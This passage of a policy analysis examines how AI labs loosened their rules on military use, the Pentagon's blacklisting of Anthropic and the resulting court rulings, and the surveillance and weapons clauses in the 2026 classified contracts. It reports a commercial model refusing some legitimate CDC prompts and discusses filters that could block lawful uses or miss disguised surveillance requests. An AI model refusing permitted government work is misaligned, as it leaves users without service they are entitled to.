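When they loosened their rules, Anthropic and Meta made their exceptions expressly for government users, and OpenAI cited its work with DARPA. In those three cases, the wish to work with government clearly contributed to the change, although none of the companies mentioned the awards that followed a year or so later. OpenAI changed its rule seventeen months before its award, too long a gap to suggest that it had that contract in mind. Google's motive is harder to judge. It changed its principles only five months before its award and gave supporting national security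 as one of its aims, but it did not name a customer or a project that the old principles had blocked.

Politics is another possible cause. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) stressed that Google acted weeks after its chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Politics may explain Google's timing, but it cannot explain the wider trend, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their rules while Joe Biden was president. Competition probably mattered too, since each company that opened its models to the military made refusal look like a bigger disadvantage and less normal for the rest.

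Rules also changed after the awards. By 29 October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This tightened the rules for most customers, who now needed permission. It also meant that whether a national security use was acceptable depended on OpenAI's decision in each case, which the public does not see. OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it published the principles announced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In them, it rejected a categorical line between offence and defence, even though it had defended the Anduril deal by pointing to its defensive purpose.

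### The labs' case for defence work

The labs first argued that democratic governments need the best AI. OpenAI (2024) made this case on 24 October, the day the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security and six weeks before the Anduril announcement. It wanted democracies to lead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google used almost the same words the following February, with "equality" in place of "fairness".

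This is a reasonable argument for working with an elected government. A democracy that cannot use advanced AI may be less able to defend itself, and a company has no obvious right to overrule voters on defence. But the argument doesn't determine which uses a lab should allow. Democracies can also spy on their own citizens or build weapons that work badly, and a lab could accept the argument and still refuse to help with either.

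Clegg also cited competition with China, writing that it and other rivals were racing to develop their own open models and that American ones should become the global standard. Such a standard spreads mainly through ordinary developers and businesses, so it is unclear how much military adoption would help. A better argument, which Clegg did not make, was that the ban held back only American contractors, since rivals could ignore Llama's licence.

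The most practical argument for loosening the rules was that the old bans prohibited harmless or useful work. OpenAI's DARPA project is an example, since finding flaws in widely used software protects civilians as well as soldiers. Clegg described Oracle using Llama to help technicians repair aircraft faster. These examples justify some change, but OpenAI could have added an exception for cyber defence and kept the rest of its ban, much as Anthropic did for intelligence analysis a few months later. The argument doesn't apply to Google, because its 2018 principles already allowed cybersecurity and several other kinds of military work.

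Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for its safe use. It did not claim that any of those frameworks contained a limit on weapons like the one it was removing.

### Could an outsider check the new rules?

Critics replied that the labs had replaced clear rules with broad principles. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy plainly disallowed military use, while the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". She noted that much of warfare is lawful, so legality is a weak test of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought a narrow ban on weapons might leave OpenAI free to support the command systems around them. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025),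 from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, made a similar complaint about Google, citing a Wired report that vague language had replaced the company's commitments.

Suppose a lab agrees to supply software that ranks people as targets for drone strikes, and the contract becomes public. This would have clearly breached OpenAI's policy before 2024, but under the policy that followed, OpenAI could argue that ranking targets is not the same as using a weapon. Google's 2018 principles would almost certainly have ruled the contract out, because the software would "directly facilitate" injury. To show a breach of Google's 2025 principles, a critic would have to prove that human oversight was not "appropriate" or that the risks outweighed the benefits, and most of the evidence would be available only to Google and its customer.

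The critics are right about this loss, but a clear rule is not always effective. OpenAI's old ban also covered harmless work, and the company would not say whether it enforced the ban. Careful review of each project could in principle stop a larger number of dangerous uses than an unenforced blanket ban. In October 2024, OpenAI said that its product policy and national security teams formally assessed every proposed national security use. It published none of the assessments and named no project it had turned down, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is.

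## What happened when Anthropic held to its limits?

Anthropic loosened its rules for the military, as its rivals did, but still refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The government responded by cancelling Anthropic's contracts and declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

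### From trusted supplier to blacklist

The relationship went well for more than a year. Claude reached defence agencies through Palantir from November 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, also through partners' platforms, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Officials praised Claude's performance. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited both disputed uses.

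The Pentagon had been demanding since the autumn that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March, in private talks that the judge described as respectful. In one email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations.

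The public argument was much harsher. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

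Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, the same week Anthropic revised its frontier safety framework. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and his ban on military contractors dealing with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks, according to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026).

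Even then, the talks continued until 4 March, when Michael sent his hopeful email about the draft contract. The same day, the news site The Information published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because "we haven’t given dictator-style praise to Trump". Telegraph India's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a ‘supply-chain risk’* reported that Amodei apologised for the memo on 5 March and that Michael said later that day there was no active negotiation. The leak may have ended the last chance of an agreement, but it cannot have caused the designation, which Hegseth had made on 3 March.

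### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon said the dispute was about one principle, that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes. In a statement printed in Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026), it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability.

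This is mainly an argument about accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, while Congress and the courts set the legal limits. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, as Hegseth pointed out when he announced the designation. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would also have to track which program they could use for which lawful order.

Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander could sensibly wait for a vendor to answer the phone during an attack. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the call Michael described was a way to relax a limit. Still, his example shows a real difficulty with fixed limits, since someone has to decide what happens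 in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance or the operation's legality or morality. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

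The Pentagon's technical argument changed. In his March memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. By August, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It now argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it.

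This version is harder to dismiss because labs do train models to refuse some requests, and no tester can try every possible prompt. There was also a minor precedent in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the judge saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. But a refusal during an operation could be dangerous whatever the supplier's motive.

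Outside the government, Thayer (2026) argued in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Thayer also accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from another supplier, but they do much less to justify stopping an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its civilian business.

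### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons on grounds of reliability. It concluded from training and testing Claude that the model could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare. KIOS quoted the company as saying that using current models this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians.

Legality does not answer this objection, because a lawful use can still be more than the product can safely do. Anthropic knew its models well, but the Pentagon knew the operational setting and tested each model before using it, so it could reply that it was at least as well placed to judge the risk. Anthropic's argument also applies only to "today's" models, so a more reliable model could remove the reason for the limit.

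Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel records, purchases and public posts for 100 million people. If an analyst needs an hour to profile one person, profiling everyone would take 50,000 analysts a full year. The shortage of analysts would then protect most people's privacy, but a language model could build the profiles instead without anyone breaking a law. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

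One reply is that Congress should update the law, and that a company should not write privacy rules through its contracts. Anthropic could answer that it was only declining to supply a service, as businesses routinely do. Its limit was also much weaker than a law, since it covered one company's product and the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

In his public refusal, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. If so, the Pentagon had lost little by accepting them, but they had not yet prevented anything.

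### Two laws, two courts

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that threatens its technology, but they define the threat differently.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
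| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: held the measures unlawful | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Lin's March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other AI providers, provided it did so lawfully (Lin, 2026). It blocked the wider punishment of Anthropic, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

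In August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, which Congress wrote with hostile actors in mind. The statute, she held, also gave Hegseth no power to bar all defence contractors from doing business with a company. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

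The judges in Washington first weighed the harm each side would suffer while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm". According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran. They left the designation in place and sped up the case.

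The September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but she was applying a different statute. He also held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

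Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor for openly enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. National Law Review added that even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might meet the definition. If the definition covers so many ordinary suppliers, they must rely mainly on officials' restraint to avoid being blacklisted.

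### Was it the refusal or the criticism?

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the different statutes do not explain why. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive. The Washington majority found that the cause was the contract dispute, not the company's advocacy. In their April order, the judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

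Both courts pointed to the Pentagon's continued negotiations after Anthropic had spoken out. The majority thought this showed that officials did not mind the company's views. Lin thought it showed that they did not really fear sabotage and wanted to punish Anthropic publicly before quietly making a deal.

Lin's best evidence is Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Her point that the measures came the day after Amodei's public refusal is weaker, because Hegseth had set that date three days earlier and had tied his threat to the contract term.

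The refusal can explain why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but it explains less well why housing and veterans' agencies also had to stop using Claude, or why contractors could not use it in unrelated work. Hegseth had threatened sweeping measures before Amodei's statement, but by then the press had covered the dispute for weeks. The refusal probably triggered the break, and the public quarrel probably made the punishment harsher.

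### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended on 1 September. By early October it had told reporters that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Taken literally, that statement also covers the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos, since the agency is part of the Pentagon.

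The result for Anthropic is mixed. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, so contractors can use Claude for non-military work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the number of suppliers the ruling could affect. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels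 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

The government is not entirely aligned on Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

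### What did refusing cost?

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, including the two-year award of July 2025. That award had a ceiling of $200 million, but nobody has published how much of it Anthropic would have received.

Anthropic feared far greater losses among its other customers. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts when it needed to prove harm, and Lin blocked the measures within a month.

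The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers and expected little disruption. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

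Anthropic could face further losses after the September ruling. Contractors cannot use Claude "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, but National Law Review noted that it is unclear whether this includes, for example, accounting software that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, which would restore part of the boycott Lin had struck down.

Yet the blacklisting did not severely damage the company. The Washington majority noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, about 4,500 times the maximum value of the lost award. The rise suggests that investors thought Anthropic could do without the Pentagon. It does not show that refusing helped the company, because demand for Claude could have raised the valuation as much or more without the refusal.

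Anthropic also gained supporters across party lines. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said it looked like "massive overreach". Former CIA director Michael Hayden and retired military leaders signed a letter of protest to Congress, and employees of rival labs backed Anthropic in court. Much of this support was for the principle that the government should not treat an American company like a foreign enemy, which someone could accept while still thinking Anthropic should have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

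### What the red lines allowed

Anthropic's limits were much narrower than a refusal to take part in war. The company had been quicker than its rivals to seek national security work, and its military terms permitted offensive cyber operations. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse intelligence on people abroad. In early March, after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Telegraph India cited a person familiar with the matter who said the military was relying on it for operations in Iran, probably to analyse intelligence and help with planning.

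The limit on weapons also did not rule out using Claude for targeting. In a June 2026 interview about Claude's reported role in military targeting systems, Bloomberg asked Amodei about an attack on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful US strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

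His answer is consistent with the wording of the limits. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the weapon is not fully autonomous, even if the officer has made a terrible mistake. It also fits Lin's finding that Anthropic lacked access to the military's prompts. There is no public evidence that Claude contributed to the strike.

But Amodei's answer shows a weakness in Anthropic's argument about reliability. The company considers current models too unreliable to attack without a human decision, yet the same errors can occur when a model summarises intelligence or ranks possible targets. An officer who faces hundreds of proposals might approve nearly all of them, like the drone operator with ten seconds for each target. Anthropic's red line would permit this, though in practice it would be close to the kind of warfare the company refused to support.

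### The lesson for other labs

Anthropic's experience showed that if a lab refused a Pentagon demand, the government might target its civilian business as well as its Pentagon business, a risk labs might not have expected before the break. The courts offered some protection, but Anthropic needed the money and the lawyers to fight two cases at once. A smaller lab that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have survived until the first ruling. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the government would treat them similarly, without any prior findings or process.

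Refusing also gave Anthropic little control over what the military did next. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of the break. A lab can keep its own model out of a use it opposes by refusing, but this prevents the military from pursuing that use only if the available alternatives are worse or their suppliers insist on similar limits.

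If the September ruling stands, it will make such limits riskier to defend. Keeping disagreements private would not necessarily protect a lab, because the majority's reasoning does not depend on public criticism. Replacing a written limit with a technical one would not be enough either. The Pentagon agreed to the classifiers in OpenAI's safety stack, which is an important difference from Anthropic's case. But if officials later came to see them as an obstacle, they could argue that OpenAI was also "manipulating" its product.

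## What limits do the classified contracts of 2026 contain?

The classified contracts of 2026 let the Pentagon use the labs' models for any lawful purpose. Most of the limits OpenAI and Google have announced either repeat existing rules or state what the parties intend. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, which bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, comes closest to a real prohibition.

OpenAI has released only selected clauses of its February agreement, and Google has released none of its April agreement. The circulating wording of Google's agreement comes from a report in The Information, which, according to The Decoder, relied on one person familiar with the matter. The table sets out the main publicly known clauses.

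| Clause | Does it forbid a use? | Who decides whether the Pentagon broke it? | Can the lab stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "all lawful purposes" | No, it permits every lawful use | The Pentagon at first, perhaps a court later | Through its filters, or by ending the contract after a breach |
| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Only what those rules already forbid | The Pentagon, which writes many of the rules | Filters might catch some cases |
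| OpenAI: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Partly, but the key word has no published definition | The Pentagon at first | Filters might catch some cases |
| OpenAI, 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance | Yes, if it is deliberate | The Pentagon at first, and it depends on intent | Filters might catch open requests |
| OpenAI, 2 March: no use by military intelligence agencies | Yes, until they sign a new agreement | Either side could check who has access | Probably, if OpenAI controls access |
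| Google: "should not be used" for certain purposes | It states an intention | The Pentagon, in practice | Google has no veto over lawful decisions |

### OpenAI's clause on weapons

OpenAI's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract sets a narrower limit, under which the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If a model assigned targets to a group of attack drones without human approval, the Pentagon would breach this clause only if another rule already required human control.

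In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, written for the AI company Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) described the sentence as a restriction followed by an exception that removes most of its force. They made the same point about the ban on automating other "high-stakes decisions", which covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a human.

### What does "lawful" require of an autonomous weapon?

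The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

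The Pentagon must test such weapons rigorously in realistic conditions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the directive's procedures also keep weapons within geographic limits and ensure that operators can stop them. When the Pentagon released the current version of the directive, Garamone (2023) explained in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

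But the Pentagon may still build fully autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense quoted an explanation, given when the directive was released, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive's standard is also human judgment, while OpenAI's clause applies where a rule requires human *control*. A commander might release a weapon over a defined area for one hour to attack any tank it finds. The commander has exercised judgment about the attack, though nobody approves individual targets. If the directive permits this, it does not obviously require human control, and OpenAI's clause may not apply. OpenAI could reply that both sides understood "control" to include this kind of judgment, but even then the clause would only repeat the directive.

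The testing requirement is probably the more useful protection for now. Language models still make confident mistakes, so a model that chose targets by itself should have trouble passing a test run honestly. But the Pentagon runs the tests and decides what counts as a pass.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Gallego worried that a quick revision could shorten testing or reduce the role of human judgment. Just Security pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. For those weapons, the Pentagon could stop requiring a human decision without buying new equipment.

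### Did OpenAI lock in the rules of February 2026?

OpenAI says a looser directive would not affect its contract, because the agreement refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld replied that the published wording does not achieve this. Lawyers who want a contract to follow the law as it stood on a certain date use a "freezing clause", and OpenAI has not published one. Howard and Versweyveld also cited *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court considered a contract that required savings banks to comply with "all applicable statutes". On their account, the Court held that the banks had to obey new laws as Congress passed them.

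Some of their other precedents are less relevant. In 1871 a railway gave a couple free passes for life, and the Supreme Court later let it stop honouring them because Congress had banned free passes. That case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract, but OpenAI's critics are mainly worried about a new permission. If the Pentagon relaxed its rules, a stricter promise to a supplier could still bind it, since companies often sell products on terms stricter than the law.

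The question is therefore whether the Pentagon made such a promise. OpenAI's best evidence that it did is the sentence on testing, which cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld think that sentence only describes existing policy, but a court might find that it binds the Pentagon to the 2023 tests. The other weapons limits refer only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, noted that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants.

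### The surveillance clauses before and after the amendment

In the February clauses, the Pentagon promised to follow the Constitution's limits on searches and the main surveillance laws when handling private information. It also promised not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. A programme that collected data on every American but deleted it after five years might count as constrained.

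The law leaves a large gap around government purchases of personal data. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, noted that military and intelligence agencies increasingly buy large sets of this data from commercial brokers. The government has never published its legal argument that these purchases are constitutional, and no independent court has ruled on them.

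After strong public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to amend their contract. Altman told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" its announcement, according to Fortune (2026). The amendment bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring through the "procurement or use" of commercial data. OpenAI published the language on 2 March. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had agreed on it but not yet signed it.

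The amendment was an improvement because it restricts a practice that the Pentagon may consider legal. It also states the Pentagon's own understanding, so officials would find it awkward to argue later that the limit doesn't cover purchased data.

The amendment's weak point is the word "intentionally". Laperruque gave the example of a military command that bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of them were American, the command would have acquired data on nearly a million Americans without setting out to track any of them. He also noted that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. An official could therefore argue that asking a model to search a purchased database is not surveillance. The amendment's reference to the "use" of commercial data counts against that argument but does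 not clearly defeat it.

OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement. The clauses OpenAI published do not include the exact wording. This limit should be easier to check than the others because it depends on who has access rather than on motives. But Laperruque asked whether intelligence officers on a joint task force could use the system, or whether an agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search on its behalf.

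### What could OpenAI do about a breach?

Under contract law, OpenAI could do little to stop a forbidden use while it was happening. Tillipman (2026) explained in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a federal contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. OpenAI has not said which kind of contract it signed. If it is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form outside the normal procurement rules, the company has only the dispute procedures it negotiated.

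OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach, but by then the Pentagon would already have used the model for the forbidden purpose. Ending the contract also might not stop the Pentagon from using the model. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

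The remaining protections are the cloud-only rule, OpenAI's own filters and its staff with security clearances, which Tillipman thought might be the most meaningful protection on paper. OpenAI describes all three as parts of the agreement, but none appears in the contract language it published. They had also not been tested in practice by early May, when an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's tools were not yet running on classified networks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

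OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. The argument is fair for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a much simpler drone, with no human decision in between. CSIS argued that a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, can itself be a weapon system. On that view, a cloud model could be part of an autonomous weapon.

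The filters would probably catch an explicit request, such as an order to list every American who attended a protest. They would have more trouble when the important facts are not in the text. An analyst might ask for the travel pattern of "person 4471" without mentioning that the person is American. Or the military might ask a model to rank ten vehicles by threat, and the request would look the same whether an officer studies the ranking or another program immediately fires at the first vehicle.

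Cleared staff could investigate suspicious cases, and the workload could be manageable. The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform handled tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. If a classified service received 5 million prompts a month and filters flagged one in every thousand, checking the 5,000 flagged prompts at five minutes each would take three people a total of about 420 hours. Access is a harder problem, because a security clearance does not entitle someone to know about every operation. Without knowing an operation's purpose, a reviewer may be unable to tell foreign intelligence work from domestic surveillance.

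OpenAI's published contract language also does not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters, while the Pentagon has the right to use the system for all lawful purposes. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thought these constraints could include technical safeguards. Altman told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", so he evidently expected the filters to last only as long as the Pentagon tolerated them.

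### Is OpenAI's deal safer than Anthropic's?

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It has a good argument on the technical side, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change Claude after delivery, whereas OpenAI says it will run and update filters on the live system. OpenAI also added a third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

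OpenAI's position looks legally weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic prohibited two uses whether or not they were lawful, while OpenAI mostly tied its limits to rules that the government interprets. Laperruque wondered why the Pentagon would accept the same restrictions from OpenAI that it had just punished Anthropic for demanding. Tillipman answered that OpenAI had left the interpretation to the government.

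If the Pentagon used a model in a lawful way that crossed both companies' red lines, it would break its terms with Anthropic, but Anthropic would probably never find out. The same use might not break any terms of OpenAI's agreement, though a filter could still block it. OpenAI's deal is therefore safer only if the filters work and the Pentagon leaves them in place.

### Google's "should not"

Google signed its agreement on 27 April 2026. It allows use for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. According to the reported wording, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

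"Not intended for" describes a purpose without forbidding anything. "Should not" is also weaker than the usual wording for a contractual duty, and Bullock said that, unlike "shall not" or "will not", it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. A court could conceivably disagree, since the clause opens with a statement that the parties agree to it, but Google would be relying on unusually weak wording.

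Even if "should not" did create a duty, the Pentagon could still use the model for autonomous weapons whenever it considered the human oversight appropriate. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case the Pentagon could use the model for mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight. Google's public statement has almost the same word order, so it does not settle whether the condition covers surveillance.

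The clause does improve on OpenAI's in one way, by expressly including "target selection". OpenAI's published wording covers only a model that independently directs a weapon, not one that proposes targets to an officer.

If Google's model selected 300 targets in a day and an officer approved each one after ten seconds, the whole review would take 50 minutes. The Pentagon could call this appropriate oversight because the officer was free to reject any target. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that with hundreds of targets and little time it is "almost impossible" to check properly for errors, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The clause gives no minimum review time, error rate or number of reviewers for judging whether the oversight is appropriate.

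Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The word "lawful" leaves Google free to object to an illegal use, but the Pentagon would make the first judgment about legality. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to The Jerusalem Post. This is the clearest difference from OpenAI, which says it controls its own filters.

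Google defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security. It said it provides access to its commercial models, including on its own infrastructure, under standard industry terms. It listed logistics, translation, cybersecurity and vehicle maintenance among the government work it supports. None of these requires a model to choose targets or monitor Americans, so a firm ban on both would not have interfered with that work.

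### The eight agreements of 1 May

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Some companies were still finalising details, and the Pentagon did not disclose payments or start dates.

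The only term the Pentagon stated for all eight was "lawful operational use". Oracle said almost the same thing in its own announcement.

More is known about Nvidia's agreement, though the details come from one unnamed person quoted in the Bloomberg report. Nvidia agreed not to impose any usage policy or licence that restricts the Pentagon more than the law does. The permitted work includes developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon promised to respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights, but with no clear arrangements for monitoring.

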